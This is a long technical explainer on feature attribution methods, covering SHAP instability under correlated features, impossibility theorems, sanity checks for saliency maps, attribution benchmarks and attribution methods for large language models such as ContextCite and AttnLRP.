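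The theorem doesn't establish how often the order changes, which is what matters in practice, because it assumes only that at least one model of each kind exists. The "coin flip" in the preprint's abstract follows under a stronger condition, that the two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike.

The researchers found a pair close to that condition in a public breast cancer dataset. Two measurements of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and they changed places in 48% of cases across 50 boosted-tree models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed places in only 2%. In Lending Club loan data, no correlated pair was unstable. Instability therefore requires similar importance as well as correlation.

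Of the 435 feature pairs in the breast cancer data, 162 were unstable, with a flip rate above 10%. This overstates the effect of retraining, because each model was also trained and tested on a different split of the data. When the training and test sets were fixed, the number fell to 102. Neural networks were less stable, with 380 unstable pairs. Sampling error in Kernel SHAP explained little of that, since repeating the calculation on one fixed network produced only 47 unstable pairs.

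Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found at least one unstable correlated pair in 52 of them (68%). They call this a conservative lower bound because 20 models per dataset are too few to detect every unstable pair. But using so few models can also produce false positives. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has about an 8% chance of exceeding the threshold in 20 models. Since one such pair is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, datasets with many correlated pairs could be counted as unstable by chance.

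In a simulated lending process with five correlated kinds of income, 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants had a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models the lender used. An attribution from the model that made the decision is correct for that model, but the same data could have led to a different reason under another model.

### What an exact value leaves open

Suppose that a model has a single feature, so there are no correlations or interactions to worry about, and that the baseline is 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(0). Here are three such models, each with an input of 2:

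| f(0) | f(2) | f(3) | Attribution at 2 | Effect of raising the input to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | +5 | −4 |
| 0 | 5 | 9 | +5 | +4 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | −3 | −4 |

In the first row, the feature contributes +5, yet raising it from 2 to 3 lowers the output from 5 to 1. The second model has the same attribution, but its output rises when the feature is raised. The third model responds exactly as the first does, but its attribution is negative because its output at the baseline is higher. The attribution depends only on the outputs at 0 and 2, so it can't be used to infer the output at 3.

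Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2024, prove a general version of this result. They imagine a user who wants to decide between two descriptions of a model's behaviour near an input, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising this feature lowers it". The user may apply any rule to the attribution. Specificity is the probability that the rule correctly recognises a model of the first kind, and sensitivity is the same for the second kind, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. For every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients,

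specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the set of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear functions outside it, as ordinary neural networks can. The proof takes one model that rises near the input and another that falls there, then uses this flexibility to alter each model outside the neighbourhood until both have the same attribution. A rule based only on the attribution must therefore give the same answer for both models.

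This theorem concerns what a user can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues misread it as showing that the two properties cannot coexist, but Shapley values have both.

The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions are useless for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider averages over simple models. One example from their family of models is f = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the baseline data average 0 and their squares average 0.6. At x = 1, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

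Such errors are more limited in a model that curves very little. Its attributions stay close to those of gradient × input, by Taimeskhanov and Garreau's bound, so a user who knows how far the feature is from its baseline can estimate the slope.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks, training ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They computed attributions for 20 test examples per network. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and used its attribution to predict whether the output would rise or fall, and whether the change would be unusually large. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

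The poor result on direction comes partly from the rule used to read the attributions, which predicted a rising output when the attribution was above a threshold. In the lender's linear score of 200 + 4 × income − 30 × missed payments, an applicant with below-average income has an attribution of −40 for income, even though earning more raises the score. The rule would fail there, but dividing −40 by the income difference of −10 gives the correct slope of 4. If the baseline is the lowest value of every feature, all differences are positive and the sign is right for any linear model. That may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with this baseline than with one at the average. The theorem doesn't depend on this rule, because it covers every possible rule.

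A zero attribution can mislead in a similar way. If f(0) = 5, f(2) = 5 and f(3) = 1, the attribution at 2 is zero, even though increasing the input to 3 lowers the output to 1. A study of cancer trials by Liu and others took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measured result. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise this interpretation, but their theorem doesn't strictly cover it, because the theorem requires features with more than a few possible values and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. The interpretation is still unsafe, because a feature's separate effect and its interactions can cancel out.

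The direct remedy is to run the model on the changed input. For small enough changes, the gradient is also reliable. For larger ones, the number of runs needed depends on how sharply the output can vary. Suppose that a feature can change by up to 0.05, that the output's slope never exceeds 1, and that the user wants to find any bump at least 0.01 high. A bump away from the edge of the range must be at least 0.02 wide, so it covers at least 40% of the range, and five runs at random values find it at least 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features change together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a comparable test needs roughly 20,000 runs.

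### Credit for a feature that can't change the output

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and irrelevant otherwise. By this standard, irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values and even outrank relevant ones. Caraker and colleagues cite Huang and Marques-Silva's 2024 work as showing that SHAP can misrank features when the inputs are binary.

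A model with two yes-or-no inputs is enough to show the problem:

| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | −2 | 2 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the value a = 1 guarantees an output of 1, and b makes no difference. If all four inputs are equally common, the average output is 0.5. Adding a first raises the expected output to 1, and b then adds nothing. Adding b first raises the expected output to 1.5, and a then lowers it to 1. The Shapley value of a is therefore (0.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0, and that of b is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, so b gets all the credit for an output that a alone guarantees.

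Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the 0.5 reflects a change in the expected output and was never meant to measure a guarantee. Someone who knew only that b = 1 would rightly expect a higher output than someone who knew nothing. The result also depends on what the input is compared with. Against the single baseline (0, 1), a gets −1 and b gets 0, which fits the logical view. But against (0, 0), a gets 1 and b gets 2, so a fixed baseline doesn't always solve the problem.

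A stronger reply is that the fault lies in the quantity being divided, not in Shapley's formula. Let v(S) be 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. The same formula then gives 1 to a and 0 to b. This version answers the logical question, but checking every possible way to fill in the remaining features is hard for a large model, and v(S) drops to 0 if the guarantee fails for even one very unusual input.

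The objection therefore refutes the common reading that a feature with a large Shapley value must matter to this particular decision, but it doesn't refute Shapley values as averages. A constructed example can't show how often that reading is wrong for trained models, but a reviewer can check a single case by changing the feature and running the model again.

### Partial remedies

Grouping correlated features removes much of the arbitrariness. The three formulas that gave identical scores to real customers had attributions of 6 and 0, 0 and 6, and −4 and 10. Each pair adds up to 6, so attributing 6 points to "income and repayment record" as a group is correct for all three. Cickovic and Serafino recommend mapping the correlations first, then grouping columns into interpretable clusters, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status. They warn that defining the groups can become a research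 task in itself when there are many correlated variables.

For a global ranking, an analyst should add the contributions within each group before taking absolute values, because −4 and 10 would otherwise count as 14 points instead of 6. Treating several features as one can also change how an interaction is divided, as it did for the two tokenisers. Above all, a group's total hides which of its features the model uses. That is unacceptable if one feature legitimately measures risk and another stands in for a protected characteristic.

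A second remedy is to report ranges. For the original credit score, income contributed between 0 and 10 points depending on the baseline, which tells a reader more than the single figure of 7. The range must cover the kind of variation that matters, however. Caraker and colleagues compared several approaches on synthetic data in which the features within each group had a correlation of 0.9:

| Approach | How often the order flipped | Pairs put in order |
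|---|---|---|
| SHAP on one model | 18.7% | All |
| SHAP on one model, repeated on resampled data | 18.8% | All |
| Average SHAP over 25 retrained models | 3.7% | All |
| Order only pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap | 3.1% | About 55% |

Repeating the calculation on one model made no difference, because this captures only the error in estimating that model's attributions. A narrow range from such repeats could give false reassurance about what would happen after retraining. The approach in the last row is more stable largely because it leaves almost half the pairs unordered, which may be the right result for features that are nearly interchangeable.

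The third remedy is the one that Caraker and colleagues propose, under the name DASH. It trains the same kind of model many times from different random starting points and averages each feature's absolute SHAP values. For the formulas 10 + 12a and 10 + 12b, averaging gives 3 and 3, a tie that reflects how little the data can distinguish the two columns. The number of models needed to keep the flip rate at 5% is about

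M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average difference between two features' attributions and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across retrained models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, Δ is only about 0.15 of σ, so the formula requires about 120.

The researchers report that averaging 25 models left a flip rate of 29.8% for that pair and averaging 50 reduced it to zero. The zero is probably an artefact, because they had trained only 50 models and so had no second 50-model average to compare with the first.

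Averaging attributions across retrained models is practical for boosted trees on tabular data, but takes too much computation for a large neural network, and a buyer who has only a pre-trained model can't retrain it. The average also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from the model in use. If the lender runs 10 + 12b, the average attributions of 3 and 3 are wrong for the formula that scores its customers. Caraker and colleagues therefore advise people debugging a particular model to report that model's own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning about instability.

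## How can an attribution be checked?

You can check an attribution for the credit score by hand because the formula is short. A network with millions of weights has no known correct attribution to compare with. You can run the network on any input and get its exact output, but that doesn't determine how to divide the output among the features.

Judging an attribution by its appearance is unreliable. If a horse classifier relies on a copyright tag, a heat map centred on the horse looks plausible but isn't faithful to what the model used. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly. They damage the model, damage the input or build a model whose workings they know, and check whether the attribution responds as it should.

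### Scrambling the model

An attribution that stays the same after a model's learning is erased can't describe what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the output back towards the input. After each step they recomputed the heat maps and compared them with the originals.

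The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so these methods passed. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

The result for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depends on whether pixels are ranked by signed or absolute value. After several blocks of layers had been randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps, and the ranking by absolute value was still similar to the original. But the ranking by signed value lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Sarpong and Commey list both methods as passing, which fits the signed ranking but not the absolute one.

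The outline remains because both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. If four pixels have values of 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the baseline is 0, random gradients of 3, −2, 0.5 and −4 give attributions of 0, 0, 0.5 and −4. Any other gradients would also give the first two pixels an attribution of 0, so a white digit on a black background keeps its shape whatever the network has learned.

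In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backprop's maps changed this time but still marked most of a digit as positive evidence. The researchers warn that an analyst could easily mistake the Integrated Gradients maps for those of a properly trained network.

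"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the failing methods to an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model. A network with one convolutional layer shows how a gradient can produce the same effect. In an even area of the image, neighbouring pixels activate the same ReLU units and so have the same gradient. At an edge, different units are active, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up in the map, even if the weights are random.

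### The dispute over randomisation

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images can cause a method to fail a sanity check. When a picture shows a single digit on an empty background, a network can respond only to the digit. A trained network and a random one may therefore have similar heat maps that are both correct.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. Both were 99% accurate. In another task, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object in both tasks, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. They conclude that the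 test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backprop.

Their evidence is example maps for two methods. It refutes the claim that Guided Backprop is always independent of the model. But for ordinary photographs with one central object, a user still couldn't tell from a Guided Backprop map whether the network had learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to treating a larger change as a better result. Testers often measure the change with SSIM, the visual similarity score. For two maps with the same average brightness, SSIM is roughly

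(2 × covariance) / (variance of map A + variance of map B)

If both variances are 1 and the maps share half their structure, the covariance and SSIM are both 0.5. For two maps of pure noise, both are 0. A lower SSIM counts as better, so pure noise scores better than maps that retain some structure. The gradients of deep networks often resemble noise, which helps to explain why they score well.

Scrambling the top layers also leaves much of the network intact, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure:

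- If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, whatever its weights.
- Some networks have skip connections, which copy values past a layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores.
- Strongly active units tend to stay influential. Suppose one unit is five times as active as another, and both receive random weights. If the stronger unit makes a positive contribution, the weaker one has only about a 6% chance of matching it.

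The ranking of methods changed when Binder and colleagues tested them by covering parts of 1,000 photographs instead. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP now did better than plain gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Several of the researchers had helped develop LRP, so they had an interest in this outcome, but the point about noise follows from the formula for SSIM. Binder and colleagues accept that an attribution should respond to the model's weights, but they advise using randomisation as a pass-or-fail test and not to rank the methods that pass.

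*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT reduces the influence of noise by averaging over samples. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the attribution becomes, instead of using similarity scores. The reasoning is that a map concentrated on a few pixels should scatter when the weights are random. A rise in complexity is evidence that the method responds to the weights, but not that the original map marked the right pixels.

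### Deleting features

A deletion test removes features in order of attribution, largest first, without changing the model. If the attribution is faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds features in the same order, and the output should rise quickly if the attribution is faithful.

Both tests check only the order in which an attribution ranks the features. For the credit score f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, any attribution that ranks income (a) above the repayment record (b) produces the outputs 22, 12 and 10. An attribution of 11 to income and 1 to the repayment record therefore does as well as the Shapley values of 7 and 5.

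The interaction makes the sizes harder to check. Deleting a removes 10 points and deleting b removes 8, but deleting both removes only 12, because each single deletion also removes the 6-point interaction. No pair of attributions, one for a and one for b, can therefore match the results of all three deletions.

A measure called infidelity quantifies the mismatch. As Sarpong and Commey define it, the tester adds up the attributions of the deleted features, subtracts the actual fall in output, squares the difference and averages over many deletions. The result depends on which deletions the tester chooses:

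| Attribution (income, record) | One feature at a time | Both together | All three deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (7, 5) | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Occlusion (10, 8) | 0 | 36 | 12 |
| LIME (8, 6) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Lower scores are better, and a different attribution scores best in each column. None of the three attributions contains a calculation error. For any fixed set of deletions, one can calculate the attribution with the lowest infidelity, so a method may score best mainly because it optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures.

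Backup features cause a similar problem. The lender that gives 10 points for a guarantor or collateral and 4 for a clean record would give an applicant with all three 14 points. Shapley values rank the guarantor and the collateral joint first, but deleting only the guarantor leaves the score unchanged because the collateral still earns the 10 points. Deleting the clean record, which occlusion ranks first, lowers the score by 4. If the tester deletes two features, following the Shapley ranking removes both the guarantor and the collateral and lowers the score by 10, while following occlusion's ranking still lowers it by only 4. Which method does better therefore depends on how many features the tester deletes.

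Deletion also creates unnatural inputs. A photograph with grey squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the model needed the deleted pixels. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each photograph with patches from a blurred copy, which keeps the colours but removes the texture. They acknowledge that different replacements would give different scores.

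A dishonest developer can exploit the artificial records that LIME and Kernel SHAP create. Slack and colleagues showed how to train a model that discriminates on real records but not on these artificial ones, so the attributions hide the discrimination. A deletion test that uses similar artificial records could miss it too.

### Deleting and retraining

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a way round the unnatural inputs in 2019. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

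1. Compute attributions for every image and remove the top pixels, say 30% of each image.
2. Train a new model on the altered images.
3. Do the same with 30% of the pixels removed at random.
4. Compare the two models' accuracy on test images altered in the same way.

If accuracy falls from 90% to 85% after random pixels are removed, but to 60% after the pixels with the highest attributions are removed, the method has found informative pixels. The new model has trained on the altered images, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, many popular methods did no better than random removal.

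ROAR requires a lot of computation: comparing five methods at five levels of removal takes 25 training runs, plus five for the random control. It also tests retrained models rather than the one under investigation. Suppose a lender scores customers with the model 10 + 12a, and a and b are equal for every customer. Deleting a from this model lowers the score of a customer with a = 1 by 12 points. But a retrained model can use b instead and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would suggest that a doesn't matter.

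The shape of the removed area can also indicate the label. If a method removes exactly the pixels that form a horse, the hole is shaped like a horse, and the new model can learn to recognise that shape. ROAR is therefore better at showing which features carry information about the label than at checking one model's attributions.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can also create a model whose important features they know. According to Sarpong and Commey, Bastings and colleagues do this for text by adding artificial shortcut words to the training data and verifying that the trained model uses them. They then check whether an attribution method ranks those words near the top.

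A model may ignore a planted shortcut, so it is important to verify that the model uses it. A comparison model that doesn't use the shortcut is just as important. Without one, the heat maps in the 2022 hospital-tag experiment would have passed a benchmark, although they also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it.

Other benchmarks compare heat maps with boxes people have drawn around objects, or highlighted words with the words people chose as evidence. These benchmarks measure agreement with human judgement. If the model used the copyright tag to identify the horse, a map that marked the horse would still score well, while a faithful map that marked the tag would score badly.

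With synthetic tables, the researcher knows how the data arose but not necessarily what the model learned from them. Suppressor variables make this gap especially clear. A suppressor has no relationship with the outcome by itself, but helps a prediction by removing a disturbance from another feature. Suppose

x₁ = signal + disturbance

x₂ = disturbance

where the signal is what the model should predict and the disturbance is unrelated to it. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 1 and the disturbance is 3, then x₁ is 4 and x₂ is 3. Against a baseline of zero, x₁ contributes +4 and x₂ contributes −3, although x₂ alone reveals nothing about the signal. Carbohydrate intake has the same role in the blood glucose example.

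Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues have built benchmarks that include suppressors and count attribution to them as an error. That standard is right for a researcher looking for signs of a disease. But the model does use x₂, since setting it to zero changes the output from 1 to 4. A method that assigns x₂ zero passes the suppressor benchmark and fails a deletion test, while a method that assigns it −3 does the reverse. Anyone who builds a benchmark therefore has to state whether its "correct" features are those related to the outcome or those the model uses.

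### Do the benchmarks agree?

Several software toolkits implement these tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, sort the measures into six groups: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and formal properties such as completeness. They find gaps in each of the main toolkits. M4 measures faithfulness but not robustness, OpenXAI relies on synthetic data, and Quantus's results do not reliably match human judgement. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still recommend Quantus as a reference implementation, which at least makes results easier to reproduce.

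Faithfulness measures often rank attribution methods differently. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures correlated only weakly, and the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. Binder and colleagues also found that the ranking reversed between randomisation and covering tests.

Some disagreement between measures is unavoidable because they test different properties. Suppose a model returns the larger of 3a and 3b. At a = 1 and b = 0.99, the gradient is 3 for a and 0 for b. At a = 0.99 and b = 1, it is 0 for a and 3 for b, although the output is still 3. The gradient is correct both times, but it would score poorly on a robustness measure because it changes so much. An edge detector would score well on the same measure, since a tiny change to a picture hardly moves its edges, yet it fails every randomisation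 test.

Scores also depend on the settings. Seth and Sankarapu list studies in which randomisation results changed with the similarity measure, the normalisation of the maps and the order in which the layers were scrambled. Faithfulness results changed with the baseline and the order of deletion. A developer could choose settings that favour a particular method, deliberately or not. A high benchmark ranking is weak evidence unless the tester fixed the settings in advance and the benchmark measures what the user wants to know.

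### A minimum check

A practitioner can't run every test, but five checks are practical for most models and catch different faults.

1. **Repeat the calculation.** Run a sampled method such as Kernel SHAP or LIME about ten times with different random seeds, and report the range for each feature. If the ranges of two features overlap, don't claim an order between them. For Integrated Gradients, which has no random sampling, double the number of steps instead.
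2. **Use a second baseline.** Choose one that a reasonable reader might have expected, such as the average approved applicant instead of the average applicant. If the main feature changes, report both results and the comparison that each one describes.
3. **Use a second method.** Before calling a difference a disagreement, follow Sarpong and Commey's advice and confirm that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and baseline, treat absent features alike and have enough samples.
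4. **Randomise the weights.** Recompute the attributions and compare the signed values, on inputs like those in actual use. Treat the result as pass or fail. A tree model has no layers to scramble, but the developer can train a copy on shuffled labels. A customer who rents a model can do neither and should report that this check is missing.
5. **Make one intervention.** Change the feature with the largest attribution to another realistic value and run the model again. Do the same with a feature whose attribution is close to zero, as a control. Write down the expected result beforehand.

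For the credit score, the report could look like this:

| Check | Result (income, record) |
|---|---|
| Original attribution | Shapley values of 7 and 5, against an applicant with neither |
| Repeat | 7 and 5 every time, because the calculation is exact |
| Second baseline | 4.25 and 3.25 against all four kinds of applicant, so the order is the same |
| Second method | 8 and 6 with LIME, so the order is the same |
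| Random weights | 0 and 4 after replacing the weights 4, 2 and 6 with −1, 3 and 2, so the attribution responds to the model |
| Intervention | The score falls from 22 to 12 without the steady income |

The score falls by 10 points in the last row, although the attribution gives only 7 to income. The other 3 points are the half of the interaction that the attribution gives to the record, so the difference doesn't mean the check has failed. This example has only two features, neither of them unimportant enough to use as a control, but a real model would usually have several that are.

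If there is time for only one of the five checks, the intervention is the best choice, because its result is a fact about the model even if the attribution that led to it is wrong.

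## Does feature attribution work for large language models?

A large language model (LLM) receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its answer one token at a time, adding each token to its input before predicting the next. The features are the tokens of the prompt, or larger units such as sentences. Because the model does not produce a single score to divide among these features, researchers usually use the probability that the model gives to the answer it produced. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so an answer with three tokens of probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. An attribution then shows how much each part of the prompt raised the probability of that exact wording.

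Interactions between features matter more in text than in most tabular data. Suppose a model that rates film reviews gives −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and +1 for "not bad". The Shapley values are +1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad". They correctly add up to +1, but a reader might conclude that "not" is a positive word, when the positive score comes only from the combination.

The number of input combinations is also far larger. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 302 digits, so nobody can calculate exact Shapley values for its tokens. Practical methods group tokens into sentences or documents, assume only a few of these matter, or trace the output back through the network without removing anything.

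### ContextCite: removing sentences

Users often give an LLM documents along with a question. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) is a method for finding the sentences in those documents that led to the answer. It works much like LIME, with sentences as the features. It removes random selections of sentences, computes the probability p that the LLM would still give its original answer, and fits a linear model to the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

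Log odds suit a linear model better than probabilities do, because probabilities can't exceed 1. Suppose the log odds of an answer are −2 with neither sentence A nor sentence B present, and that A adds 4 and B adds 2. Adding B raises the log odds by 2 whether or not A is present, but it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.50 without A and only from 0.88 to 0.98 with A.

The regression uses LASSO, which sets most coefficients to zero, so it can work with fewer runs than there are sentences if only a few sentences matter. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences because two sentences accounted for most of the effect. Removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 runs.

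Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets (two of questions and one of news summaries). They measured how far the answer's log probability fell when they removed the highest-ranked sentences, and how well the attributions predicted the effects of removing sentences at random. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Attention weights did almost as well on Llama but poorly on Phi.

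Both measures test what ContextCite was fitted to predict, so they favour it. They show that the method predicts the effect of removing sentences well, but not that the sentences it finds support the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call finding the sentences that led to an answer contributive attribution, and finding those that support it corroborative attribution. If a report states that a company "narrowly missed" its profit target and the model answers that the company met it, a contributive method should find the misread sentence, while a corroborative method should find nothing because no sentence supports the answer.

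### Adding combinations of words

A linear model can't capture how "not" reverses the meaning of "bad" in "not bad". *SPEX* (2025) therefore also searches for combinations of features, assuming that only a few have much effect. With 100 features and combinations of up to five, it needs about 20,000 model runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It builds on the finding that when several words interact strongly, smaller groups of the same words usually matter too. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns well, so *ProxySPEX* fits them to the model's outputs for masked inputs and extracts the most important combinations from the trees.

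On four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear model did. Butler and colleagues also cite earlier results in which SHAP predicted the model's outputs on masked inputs worse than a constant would have. That comparison is somewhat unfair because SHAP isn't fitted to predict random removals, but it is a good reason not to use token-level SHAP values to guess the effect of deleting half a prompt. ProxySPEX needed about 200 terms to keep its accuracy, which makes its attribution harder to read.

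### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose a user supplies an encyclopedia article and asks for the capital of France. Removing the sentence about Paris hardly changes the answer, because the model learned that fact in training. ContextCite will therefore give the sentence a low score even though it supports the answer.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this with 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question came with six passages, three from a collection they used to fine-tune the model and three from a collection they left out of the fine-tuning. They compared ContextCite and three other methods before and after fine-tuning, using three models with 8 or 32 billion parameters.

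The rankings changed considerably. Agreement between the two was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical and the top places count most. Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.3. Trinh and colleagues treat this change as a failure because, in their view, a passage that supports the answer should keep its rank regardless of what the model has learned. This criterion is closer to a test of corroboration. If the model can now answer without a passage, a lower contributive score is correct. Fine-tuning on unrelated text would be a useful control, because some of the change may come from retraining itself.

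They also adapted each method to label passages as new to the model or already learned. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A user therefore can't tell from a low score whether a passage is irrelevant or repeats what the model already knows. A system that automatically deletes low-scoring passages could remove the evidence a person needs to check the answer.

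### AttnLRP: tracing relevance through attention

Attribution by removing text requires running the model many times. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs. In a transformer, each token collects information from other tokens through attention. The network scores each of those tokens, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' values. The usual LRP rules assume fixed weights, but attention weights depend on the input.

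Suppose two tokens have attention scores of 1.1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Their values are 4 and 8, so the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. AttnLRP divides a relevance of 5 as follows:

- **Products.** The two products are 3 and 2. Each divides its relevance equally between weight and value, so the values get 1.5 and 1, and so do the weights.
- **Softmax.** A score x with weight s gets x × (R − s × total), where R is the relevance of its weight and the total covers all the weights. The first score gets 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41, and the second gets 0.

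The number is negative because more attention to the first token would mean less to the second, which has the higher value. The values and scores together receive only 2.09 of the original 5. AttnLRP assigns the rest to a constant, because softmax produces weights even when every score is zero. The contributions therefore needn't add up to the output. A third rule passes relevance unchanged through the steps that rescale numbers between layers, where a direct approximation at the current input would lose almost all of it.

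Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods in two ways. For Llama 2, they replaced tokens in order of attribution, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two curves, where a larger gap is better. For two other models, they checked how often the highest-ranked token lay inside the passage that people had marked as the answer to a question.

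| Method | Film reviews, Llama 2 | Next word, Llama 2 | Answer passage, Mixtral | Answer passage, Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |
| CP-LRP (earlier LRP for transformers) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% | 3% |

The last two columns assume that the model used the marked passage, an assumption that Achtibat and colleagues admit isn't entirely accurate. AttnLRP's main advantage is speed, since it needs about two ordinary runs and one backward pass for each output it explains, whereas removing 1,000 tokens one by one takes 1,000 runs. But AttnLRP requires access to the model's weights.

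*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP isn't implementation-invariant. In the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, for example, the attributions depend on the order of multiplication, because AttnLRP splits the credit for each multiplication equally between its two factors. If a network multiplies 2 and 3 first, they get 6 each and 4 gets 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they get 6 each and 2 gets 12. Shapley values with a baseline of zero would give each number 8 in either order.

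You et al. also compared attributions with the effect of removing each token alone, using BERT, a small language model from 2018. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, which doesn't trace relevance through softmax. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal (0.25 and 0.26). However, single removals are a doubtful standard, because when the researchers removed many tokens in ranked order from the longer reviews, the ranking from single removals did worse than AttnLRP's (3.14 against 6.36). The dependence on the order of multiplication is a flaw, but the weak correlations are not good evidence that AttnLRP is unfaithful.

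### Attribution inside the network

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to individual neurons. When a small model, Phi-1.5, completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", Achtibat and colleagues found a relevant neuron that responds to text about cold. After they switched it off and strongly activated a neuron associated with sweets, the model's output said that the bear lives in a candy store.

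Attribution graphs, such as those researchers at Anthropic published in 2025, extend this idea from single neurons to chains of influence. The researchers replaced parts of the network with a substitute trained to imitate them, whose units more often correspond to recognisable concepts. For one prompt and one output token, the graph shows how the input activates these units, how the units activate one another and how they affect the output. The substitute is imperfect, so some of the influence ends up in error terms that nobody can interpret. The 2025 graphs also hold the attention weights fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to one passage rather than another. Attribution graphs are more useful to researchers studying a mechanism than to someone who needs an explanation for every answer.

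### Long prompts and long answers

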